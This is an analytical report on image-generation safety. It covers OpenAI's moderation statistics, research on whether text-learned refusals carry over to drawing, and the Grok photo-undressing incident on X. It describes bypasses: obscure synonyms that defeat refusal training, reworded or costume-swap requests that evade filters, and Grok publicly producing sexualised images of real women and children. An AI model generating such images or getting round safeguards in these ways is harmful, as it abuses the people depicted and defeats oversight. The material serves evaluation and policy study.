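| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
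| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The results for sexual content differed from those for other categories. Sunburst answered only about 10% of these requests with a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked about 89%. For political requests, the proportions were nearly reversed.

OpenAI counts a request as blocked whether the prompt check stopped it at the start or the output filter stopped the finished image, and it does not give separate figures. The 89% therefore does not mean that Sunburst drew a sexual picture in 89% of cases. OpenAI had reported the two layers separately for Images 2.0, so the newer results are less informative. The 89% does show that protection against sexual pictures comes mostly from checks around the image model, but how the model would behave without them is unknown.

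This makes the result sensitive to small changes in the checks. If every block was correct, the safeguards stopped 99.4% of the unsafe results for sexual requests. If that rate fell to 95%, the share of sexual requests that result in an unsafe picture being shown would rise from about 0.5% to 4.5%. For political requests, a 95% rate would raise the share only from 0.35% to about 0.5%, because the model itself produces a safe picture much more often.

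The rate could worsen if OpenAI released a faulty update or if users found wording that the checks misclassify. Filters protect only the product they are part of, and people who download an open image model can switch off its external filter. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested five open models with their external filters off, then ran moderation tools on the images. The tools seldom flagged harmless images but missed many harmful ones.

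An output filter is still useful because it checks the picture itself rather than inferring its content from the request, and a developer can revise it without retraining the image model. The weakness is that the system depends heavily on the prompt check and the output filter, which together blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual requests.

### Limits of a fixed set of prompts

None of the differences in unsafe rates between the models is statistically significant by OpenAI's own test. Sunburst's unsafe rate for sexual requests was a quarter of that for Images 2.0, but the difference may be only three pictures. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 193, which would mean that Sunburst let through one unsafe picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. The extremism figures are consistent with a set of only 39. OpenAI's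 summary, that the new models perform on a par with Images 2.0 or better, is fair, but its data do not establish that they let through fewer unsafe pictures.

The rate depends as much on the prompts as on the model. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% in instant mode in April, but 1.64% when OpenAI ran it again as the baseline for Images 2.5. The prompts, the grading or the safeguard settings may have differed. Whatever the cause, the headline figures from successive cards do not form a reliable trend.

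OpenAI cautions that its findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and to the safeguards as configured for the test. Real attackers reword a request when it fails, and a fixed set does not include those reworded attempts. If the developer also uses the set to improve its filters, scores on it may rise faster than safety improves.

The results also do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use, since most people do not ask for forbidden pictures. Still, if one in every 10,000 of the 3 billion weekly images came from a request like those in the test, an escape rate of 1% would mean about 3,000 unsafe pictures a week. The one in 10,000 is an illustrative figure, because OpenAI has not published the true proportion in its cards.

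A fixed set can also leave out whole kinds of harm. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures that look innocuous but serve a harmful purpose, such as a forged record, a fake app screen or a cheerful cartoon poster giving unsafe advice about medicines. GPT Image 2, the version of Images 2.0 for developers, had the highest refusal rate, but it was only 5.38%. Its pictures also scored highest for carrying out the harmful request, at 4.93 out of 5.

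Three AI models assigned these scores, and human raters largely agreed with them on a sample of 300 images. OpenAI's rules may permit some of the requests, so the refusal rate does not measure how often the system failed to enforce those rules. But it does fit OpenAI's own results, in which requests involving wrongdoing had the highest unsafe rate for both versions of Images 2.5. A filter can recognise nudity or blood from what is visible, but to recognise a forged receipt it has to infer how someone would use the image.

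Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in filters built specifically for image safety, which caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of harmful pictures. These filters did not include OpenAI's own. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 check a list of conditions for each harmful purpose, it caught 90.8% and flagged none of 200 harmless pictures. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what developers tell a filter to look for.

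The same study directly compares pictures with text, which OpenAI's cards do not. Five people rated 100 pairs, each a generated picture and its textual counterpart, for how well they would serve the harmful purpose. The pictures scored higher for every purpose, and the gap was widest for fabricated evidence and fake interfaces. The ratings measure only apparent usefulness, since nobody tried the pictures on a victim. Still, they are evidence that image output adds to the risk of some kinds of fraud even when a chatbot would already write the words.

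### Severe risks: from expert opinion to converted tests

OpenAI ran no new tests for severe risks when GPT-4o gained image output in 2025. For Images 2.0, it considered the three categories in its Preparedness Framework and handled them differently from one another.

OpenAI set cyberattacks and AI self-improvement aside, arguing that an image model cannot write and run code. This is largely convincing as a claim about marginal risk, because a picture of a program is a poor substitute for the program, and anyone using ChatGPT can ask for text instead. However, the argument assumes that the safeguards on text and images are equally strict. If an image filter allows a request that a text filter would stop, the image adds some risk, even if the user has to copy the code out by hand. The argument also fits the image model better than it fits thinking mode, which uses a reasoning model and tools.

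To test biological risk, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert review generated pictures. Because a limited number of them might have helped a novice, OpenAI applied the safeguards it would use for a model with "high" capability in biology. It used a monitor to screen every input and output against its biological policy for images, and tested the monitor on 772 relevant pictures. The company says the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text safeguards, but publishes neither figure. It also reviews conversations afterwards and can suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

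The finding followed from an ability OpenAI was promoting. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) that the company presented Images 2.0 as a way for professionals to make accurate, complex charts and scientific diagrams.

An advantage of expert review is that the expert judges what a user would actually receive, including a diagram's layout as well as its facts. But OpenAI does not say how many pictures the expert saw or how many raised concern. It also reports no trial with novices and no comparison with ChatGPT's written answers or with published diagrams. The review therefore shows that the model can produce accurate pictures of this kind, but not whether they help a novice more than text would. Applying the stricter safeguards was sensible given that uncertainty, although OpenAI does not report how many harmless biology diagrams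 they block.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted existing language-model tests to image output, much as it had converted written questions to speech for GPT-4o. It told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer by the test's usual criteria. It did this for biology and cyberattacks, so its assessment of cyber risk now rested on measurement as well as argument. OpenAI reports that neither Sunburst nor Flare crossed the "high" threshold in either field. It still kept the biological safeguards as a precaution, and it again relied on argument to set aside the risk of AI self-improvement.

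A test that requires answers as images can understate what a model knows. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,164 questions from existing text tests and gave them to models that produce both text and images. Each model answered once in text and once by drawing the answer. In a control task, it only had to draw an answer the researchers supplied. The models did well in text and in the control task but poorly when they had to work out the answer and draw it. Skill at drawing supplied answers hardly predicted skill at drawing answers they had to work out, so bad lettering was not the main problem. A low score on a biology test answered in images could therefore mean that the model can give the answer in text but fails to carry it over into an image.

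The handicap may be smaller for OpenAI's models. In *UEval* (2026), a benchmark that scores text and images separately, every model scored higher on text, but the gap was much narrower for the leading commercial models. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-Image-2.5 in *Pixel is All You Need*. They gave it pictures of printed cards, each with a short question and an empty box for the answer, and it filled in 98.0% of them correctly.

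How it did so is relevant to what OpenAI's severe-risk tests measured. Many image generators rely on a rewriter, a language model that expands the user's request into a fuller prompt. With its rewriter on, the open model Qwen-Image-2.1 answered 86% of the cards. When Chu and colleagues deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, it answered none. The language model had solved the problem, and the image generator had only drawn the result. The researchers could not switch off the equivalent step in GPT-Image-2.5, but they cite OpenAI's documentation, which describes a language model revising the prompt before generation.

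If the same step was active in OpenAI's severe-risk tests, the scores reflect a language model's knowledge, which the image model only renders as a picture. OpenAI could then raise the scores by attaching a stronger language model, without releasing a new image model that would prompt another assessment. If the step was switched off, the results may have little bearing on the product people use. OpenAI does not specify whether the step was active or whether the model could refuse during the tests, and it publishes no scores.

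Grading only the final answer also ignores the picture. A novice might learn more from a clear diagram than from a paragraph with the same facts. The expert review of Images 2.0 could detect that difference, but a test that checks one line of text cannot. OpenAI describes no new expert review for Images 2.5, even though it lists more accurate infographics among the model's improvements. An assessment of image output needs both the converted tests, which are better for comparing an image model with a text model, and expert review, which is better for finding out what pictures add.

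### Watermarks and provenance data

OpenAI can also mark images that pass its filters as AI-generated. Since 2024 it has attached C2PA metadata to its images, a signed record, in a format shared across the industry, of where a file came from and how it was made or edited. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that this metadata is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or changes the file format.

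Images 2.0 therefore added an invisible watermark to the picture itself. In May 2026 OpenAI adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, and opened a public tool that checks for the watermark and the metadata. The company says a watermark can survive changes such as screenshots better than metadata can, but gives no figures.

If the tool finds no signal, the picture may still have come from ChatGPT and had its marks removed, or it may have come from another company's generator, which the tool did not cover at launch. OpenAI says a positive result indicates that its tools generated or exported the content. A genuine photograph that someone only brightened in ChatGPT might also test positive, so a positive result alone would not show that the scene was invented.

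Marking helps most when a picture is used as false evidence. A journalist who received the picture of the councillor with her envelope could check it for a mark before publishing. Marking does much less for someone who appears in a fake sexual image, because the image harms her even if nobody believes it.

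## Refusals across output types: experiments on models that write and draw

OpenAI's system cards for image generation mostly report tests of whole products, including their filters, so they show little about whether a model that has learned to refuse requests in text will also refuse to draw. Open models are better for studying this because researchers can control the training and leave out the filters.

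The main experiment comes from ETH Zurich. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) first asked whether a model can describe in words what it can draw. If it can't, refusals it learned in words may not cover everything it can draw.

### Drawing what the model cannot describe

The researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-5, draw nine famous film posters from memory and describe the same posters in separate conversations. An AI grader checked each result against a list of requirements for that poster, and the researchers verified the grading by hand. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements, while the descriptions failed 45%. The description of one Harry Potter poster gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Malfoy, none of whom appears on it.

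The checklist was somewhat unfair to text because it included a point for each major invented detail the grader had found in a first round. The descriptions contained about 95% of these details and the pictures none. Without these points, the error rates in the grading run that Aerni and colleagues publish in full are still about 35% for text and 5% for pictures. The researchers chose posters that the model could draw well, so the result doesn't mean that models are generally more accurate in pictures than in words.

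OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, so the poster test can't show whether the gap exists within a single network. Aerni and colleagues therefore tested Janus-Pro and Harmon, two open models, each of which can write and draw. They trained each model on 600 synthetic portraits paired with invented names. Given a name, the models drew the right eyes, hair and accessories far more often than not. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, the models scored little better than the 20% or so expected from guessing.

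The researchers had adjusted only the language part of each network, so the new knowledge was stored in the same part that writes the answers. But during this training, the networks only had to produce pictures. Aerni and colleagues suggest that the poster result has a similar cause, since a film's title appears online next to its poster much more often than next to a detailed description of the poster.

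### The safety test on Janus-Pro

For the safety test, the researchers used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first trained Janus-Pro on 50 photographs so that it linked feet with an obscure phrase that had fewer than ten Google results. The phrase represented a code word from an online forum that would appear in the training data without the developer knowing. They then trained the model to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet and to accept 110 harmless requests. They ran the whole procedure three times to produce three models.

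On average, the three models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word, but only 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. Two of them never refused the phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. All three accepted every harmless request. The refusal training also left their drawing ability intact, since they could still draw recognisable feet when the researchers tested image generation separately.

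Aerni and colleagues attribute the failure to the same gap between words and pictures. The refusal training worked on the ordinary words for feet, but the model linked the obscure phrase directly to the visual concept, without connecting the phrase to those words.

This fits the portrait results, but the safety test doesn't establish it. The researchers do not report asking the models what the phrase meant, which would have shown whether the link was missing in text. A text-only model might also fail to refuse an unfamiliar synonym simply because its safety training never included it. Because the refusal training used requests for pictures from the start, the experiment does not compare refusing to write with refusing to draw.

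It does show that a developer can test a model with every familiar name for a forbidden subject, get good scores, and still not know that the model will draw the same subject under another name. The three models also differed from one another despite having the same training examples, so a good result for one training run is weak evidence about the next.

### Benchmarks that compare writing and drawing

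Two benchmarks from 2026 test the same models on harmful requests for text and for pictures. UniSAFE, by Lee and colleagues, has 6,802 test cases covering seven combinations of input and output. Three AI judges graded the results, and their average scores closely matched those of human raters. Given typed requests, GPT-5 produced harmful text in 6.2% of cases and harmful pictures in 26.4%. When the request was to combine two uploaded pictures into one, the rate rose to 34.8%.

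The other benchmark is Uni-SafeBench, which has 2,939 harmful requests. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, found that open models that can both write and draw refused between about 1% and 52% of the requests for text, but none of the requests for pictures.

The zero refusal rate reflects how the models work more than what they learned. In many open models, the user or the surrounding software selects an image mode, and the model then generates a picture whatever the request. Peng and colleagues say this separate pipeline makes refusal structurally difficult. Aerni and colleagues left Harmon out of their safety test because it always outputs an image in its image mode. Janus-Pro refused none of Peng and colleagues' picture requests, but after the training, when it was free to answer in words, it refused 89% of the plainly worded requests for feet.

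GPT-5 blocked some picture requests in UniSAFE, but all of those refusals came from the surrounding system, which returned an error or no output. Most of its text refusals were written replies from the model itself. A low rate of harmful pictures from GPT-5 would therefore be evidence about OpenAI's filters, and would not show that the model had carried its refusals over from text.

A model that never refuses doesn't always produce more harm, as the results for three open models that appear in both benchmarks show.

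| Model | Harmful text, Lee and colleagues | Harmful pictures, Lee and colleagues | Harmful text, Peng and colleagues | Harmful pictures, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 50.3% | 64.1% | 34.0% | 19.7% |
| BAGEL | 54.5% | 66.8% | 46.3% | about 22% |
| Show-o2 | 54.1% | 65.8% | 9.7% | 20.8% |

Lee and colleagues found pictures worse than text for all three models, while Peng and colleagues found the opposite for Janus-Pro and BAGEL. Neither benchmark can show which output type is worse in general, because both use different requests for text and for pictures. In UniSAFE, the picture tasks share the same harmful goals, but the text tasks have different ones, including cyberattacks and scams. For Gemini, Lee and colleagues also had to use one model for text and another for pictures.

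A model can also seem safe because it lacks ability. If it draws a muddled image instead of the violent scene someone asked for, the judge may count the result as harmless. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. Show-o, an early model with a small language component, gave harmful answers to 15.5% of typed requests, while its successor, Show-o2, which has a different and more capable language model, did so for 54.1%.

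To isolate the effect of the output type, researchers would need to request the same harmful content in both types, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-4o's answers in text and speech. This is harder with images because a forged passport has no close equivalent in prose, whereas a spoken answer contains the same words as a written one.

Peng and colleagues also gave the same text requests to several models and to the text-only model from which they were built. The original, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests, compared with 9.7% for Show-o2, 25.7% for Tar-7B and 46.3% for BAGEL. The probability that a model's first word would begin a refusal averaged 94% for the original, 17% for Tar-7B and almost zero for BAGEL.

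Learning to draw may not be the cause, since any further training can weaken refusals if it includes no safety examples. Whatever the cause, a safety assessment of the original Qwen model would be badly out of date for BAGEL, even if BAGEL were used only for text.

### Refusal directions and changes of input

Some researchers look for the mechanism inside the model. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a refusal direction, researchers record the activations for requests the model refuses and for requests it accepts, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

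refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for accepted requests

The result is a list of numbers that gives the direction from acceptance towards refusal. Shifting the activations in that direction during a new request makes a refusal more likely. If a direction calculated from text also works on pictures, refusals in text and pictures probably rely partly on the same mechanism.

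In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tried this with models that take in images and video. They calculated the refusal direction from text alone, then strengthened it while three models captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones. But they also refused many safe images, and at one layer Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them.

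This happened because any image shifted the activations towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues measured this shift using randomly coloured images that depict nothing, then subtracted it. With this and a few other corrections, their method raised one model's refusals by 59.4 percentage points on a set of harmful video requests. The method needed no harmful images or videos for training.

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, an existing benchmark that gives each request in two versions, one in text and one that combines text with an image. Refusal rates were lower for the version with an image, by an average of 31.6 percentage points in four open models, 26.0 points in GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1 points in Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers pushed the activations for requests with images past the point at which the models refused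 text, the models refused these requests too, including harmless ones. The refusal mechanism therefore still worked for requests with images, but most of the harmful ones did not trigger it.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a shared mechanism for refusing harmful text and images. The researchers searched ten models for the individual units that drive refusal. For text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and disabling these units cut refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images found at most nine units, and disabling them had no consistent effect.

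These results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that the text units remained the main route to refusal even when the request came with an image. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when they showed the models a harmful photograph with a neutral question, and from 61% to 100% when the image contained the harmful request in writing. The models seem to have one main mechanism for refusing, which they learned from text, and photographs trigger it unreliably. In a further small test, *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that written safety guidance worked less well in all three models tested when the harmful instruction was inside an image.

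### From changed inputs to changed outputs

Most research on whether refusals carry over changes the type of input the model receives, while the model still answers in text. This tests whether the model recognises a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Testing a new output type shows whether recognising the request still makes the model refuse when it would respond with something other than text.

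A typed request for a violent picture is in words, the form that models recognise best, so the drops that Zhang and colleagues measured may not occur. Good results on input tests are also limited evidence, because a model may recognise the request perfectly and still draw the picture if its image mode has no way to refuse. The input studies bear most directly on photo editing, in which people upload one picture and receive another, so neither the input nor the output is only text.

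Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) studied a change of output in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* They calculated a safety direction in text-only language models from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. They then translated that direction into the internal representations of separate image and video generators, using only harmless prompts to work out the translation. The translated direction reduced unsafe pictures about as well as directions calculated from unsafe prompts in the generators themselves.

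This is good evidence that something learned in text can make pictures safer. But Poppi and colleagues applied the direction to the part of each generator that processes the written prompt, so the transfer was from one text-processing component to another. The researchers also had to calculate the translation and apply it to every request, so the transfer was not automatic. And the generators still drew the scene instead of refusing, with much the same composition but less of the unsafe content.

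### When a text assessment can be reused

A developer who adds image output to a chatbot could reasonably rely on its earlier refusal tests if every request still passes through the model that was tested, and if that model can decline before any drawing starts. An unchanged chatbot that sends requests to a separate image generator can meet both conditions, but only for people who have no other access to the generator. A single network that has been trained further to draw fails the first condition, because it is no longer the model that was tested. Its developer should at least repeat the text tests, which takes little work because the questions and grading already exist.

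Even then, the developer would need some direct evidence that refusals carry over from text to images. A modest set of paired requests would be enough, with each pair asking for the same harmful content once in words and once as a picture. The output filters should be switched off because they could hide a difference. The set should include unusual names for forbidden subjects, given what happened with Janus-Pro, and uploaded photographs if the product accepts them. If the text and image scores were close, the developer could reasonably use the much larger body of text results in place of image tests that nobody had run.

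Those results could still cover only harms that exist in both text and images. Text refusals don't show how a model will handle a request to undress someone in a photograph, because the text version of the product could not have produced the image.

Tests of dangerous knowledge need separate treatment because they measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. GPT-5 correctly drew details of film posters that it got wrong in writing, while Jiang and colleagues found models that could write correct answers but not draw them. Laboratory diagrams are rarer online than film posters and harder to memorise, so the poster result may not apply to them. Still, a low score on a written test does not set an upper limit on what a model could reveal in pictures.

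## Image editing on a social network: Grok on X, 2025 to 2026

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X, formerly Twitter, used its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The numbers far exceeded what researchers had recorded on earlier deepfake sites. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Grok had been producing images since 2024, so a new output type can't explain the timing. But X had since changed whose photographs people could edit, where the results appeared and who could use the feature.

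### From generating images to editing strangers' photographs

Grok first produced images on X in 2024, according to *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. During 2025, X let users tag the @Grok account under a post and receive a public reply. By April 2025, mobile app users could press on a picture in someone else's post and have Grok edit it, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025).

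The abuse started soon afterwards. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for "nudifying" photos* cites a May 2025 report that Grok was answering requests such as "remove her clothes" and posting the results publicly.

In late December 2025, X added an edit button to pictures on its website. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the button worked on any image on X and that people who posted images could not opt out. Some users suggested posting pictures as GIFs because the button didn't appear on them.

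On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times obtained these totals from a company that collects posts on X (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

| Date | Change | What changed |
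|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grok generates images for X users | Output type |
| By April 2025 | App users can edit pictures in other people's posts | Input |
| By May 2025 | Grok posts edited pictures as public replies | Distribution |
| Late December 2025 | Edit button appears on the website | Ease of use |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk shares a bikini picture | Publicity |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers | Access |
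| 14 January 2026 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Limits on content |

Musk first put the responsibility on users, saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that the Grok account had meanwhile posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent. The chatbot generates posts on that account, so this is weak evidence of what xAI was doing.

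X first restricted the feature with a paywall, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and digitally undress people. Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026) reported that on 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The company also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

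After the second step, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

### How many images, and of whom

There are four counts of images from the surge itself. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify 20,000 Grok images by what the people in them were wearing. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a single day's output, and Bloomberg reported the analysis in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for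 Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, provides a fifth count. It covers a later period, after X had introduced its restrictions.

| Count | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
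| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by @Grok | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million of 4.6 million |
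| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, with which Grok complied | 3.05% |

The January totals are closer than they look because they cover different groups and periods. The Center's three million covers everyone over eleven days, while the Times's 1.8 million covers only women over nine. The Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Oh's hourly rate equals about 160,000 images a day, and the Times's total averages about 200,000 a day.

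Sampling error is small, because a random sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65% to within about one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The Center counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A joke picture of a politician in a bikini would count, and so would a picture a woman had requested of herself.

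None of the January counts established how many of the people shown had consented. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence from a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. However, these figures cover every use of Grok, including factual questions, and perhaps only a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

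The estimate for children is based on far fewer pictures. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a generated face adds an error that nobody has measured.

In Bouchaud's sample, Gemini classified 2% of the pictures as showing someone aged 18 or under, whatever they were wearing. A manual check of those pictures found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. These made up 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% in the Center's. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center classified them by what they showed, not by a legal test.

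Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition and came closer to measuring abuse. They collected about two million public Grok conversations and kept those in which Grok had generated an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested an intimate image of a real person and received it. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those 57, the confirmed cases make up 2.94% of the conversations kept.

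The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers checked the AI model against human judgement on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, and their reported recall of 0.983 is consistent with one missed case. If one in 100 of the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations contained a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be about 4%. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate, and the only reviewer could also have confirmed too many cases. Still, the researchers' view that few cases were missed depends on a very small check.

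The requests in the confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could therefore have prevented a good part of this abuse by suspending a few accounts, even without changing the image generator.

### What would have remained without each cause

Image output, photo editing, public replies and weak limits caused the harm in combination, so nobody can assign each one a percentage of it. Asking what harm would have remained if X had removed one of them is more useful.

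The incident required image output, but X users had been able to generate images since 2024, and the earliest recorded episode of this kind was in May 2025. An assessment made when Grok first gained image output would have had to anticipate functions that X added later.

Photo editing made Grok much more dangerous to private people. A generator that works only from text can produce a recognisable likeness only of someone whose face it has learned, which in practice means a public figure. Gemini recognised a public figure in 6% of Bouchaud's images. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, although their AI model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time. About 81% of the targets in their study appeared to be women.

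Public replies made the abuse faster and more visible. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that people used to follow to make and share a sexual deepfake: find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four with a single reply. The photograph was already there, and Grok posted the result under it, where the person in the picture and her followers could see it.

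The scale was also new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a still picture. X also had other sources of abuse. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem goes much further than Grok, and quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

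Removing Grok's public replies would not have stopped people from making the images. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, cites reporting that xAI's separate Grok Imagine service produced far more explicit pictures and videos than the account on X. AI Forensics also examined two thousand user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity. It doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such content is in private use, but they do show that a serious problem remains when the activity moves out of public view.

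The evidence points most strongly to weak limits on what Grok would generate. Plain requests worked, with no tricks needed. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images at the end of December. By 13–14 January, when Grok was still generating images from real photographs and posting them publicly, the share had fallen below 10%.

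The paywall complicates that comparison because verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. It probably explains most of the fall in the number of images. New filters probably explain most of the fall in the sexualised share, since the remaining users were not necessarily more restrained. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 also suggest that a product can edit photographs and still block most sexual requests, since its safeguards blocked about 89% of them.

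Better filters would have to do more than look for words such as "naked". In the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 60.4% of conversations included a request for more revealing clothes, 54.1% asked for a sexualised outfit and 42.2% asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. Other requests were for a change of pose or a more transparent fabric. Some users added a second picture, of a costume, and told Grok to put it on the person in the first, so the words and each picture could be non-sexual on their own.

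Fontana and colleagues found the 3% rate after X had introduced both restrictions. They had no comparable data from before January, so they can't tell how much the restrictions helped. Abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied, and the rate exceeded 6% on one day.

Publicity was a further cause of the rise in volume on 31 December. Every account of the edit button dates it to between about 24 and 29 December, but the number of images rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post. Although the two events are too close together to separate their effects cleanly, the post appears to have shown a very large audience what an existing function could do.

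### Two duties to look again before a change

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and places extra duties on the largest ones, including X. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. They must also send the European Commission an ad hoc report before they deploy functions with a critical impact on those risks.

This trigger depends on how a function affects risk, so it can apply to an edit button as easily as to a new output type. Its weakness is that the platform is the first to judge whether the impact is critical. The platform also decides what to include in its regular reports. X has published three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none of them mentions or assesses Grok.

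AI Forensics notes that X acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk in its 2025 report, without naming Grok, and listed safeguards such as matching uploads against known abuse images. Such matching does little against an image Grok has just created, because nobody has yet added it to a database. Vergnolle adds that in one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

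She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. This is hard to dispute for the public version, which replies under X posts from an X account. The argument is weaker for Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics says the DSA did not cover as of January 2026.

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes a similar duty. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that services on which users share content must assess the risk of illegal material and update the assessment before making any significant change. The initial duty to assess took effect on 16 March 2025. Grok could already generate images by then, so X's first assessment should have covered that feature. The website's edit button came nine months after that date, when the duty to reassess clearly applied.

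Whether the button was "significant" is less obvious. App users could already edit other people's pictures, so someone could describe the change as the same function in a new place. But the button made the function much easier to find, people had no way to protect their photographs, and X had the May 2025 episode as a warning. A company that checked only whether Grok could do something new might have missed these facts.

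Musk's post on 31 December would not have met either trigger, because a post does not change the service. At that point, X was obliged to act under its continuing duties to manage known risks and deal with illegal content.

### The investigations in late 2026

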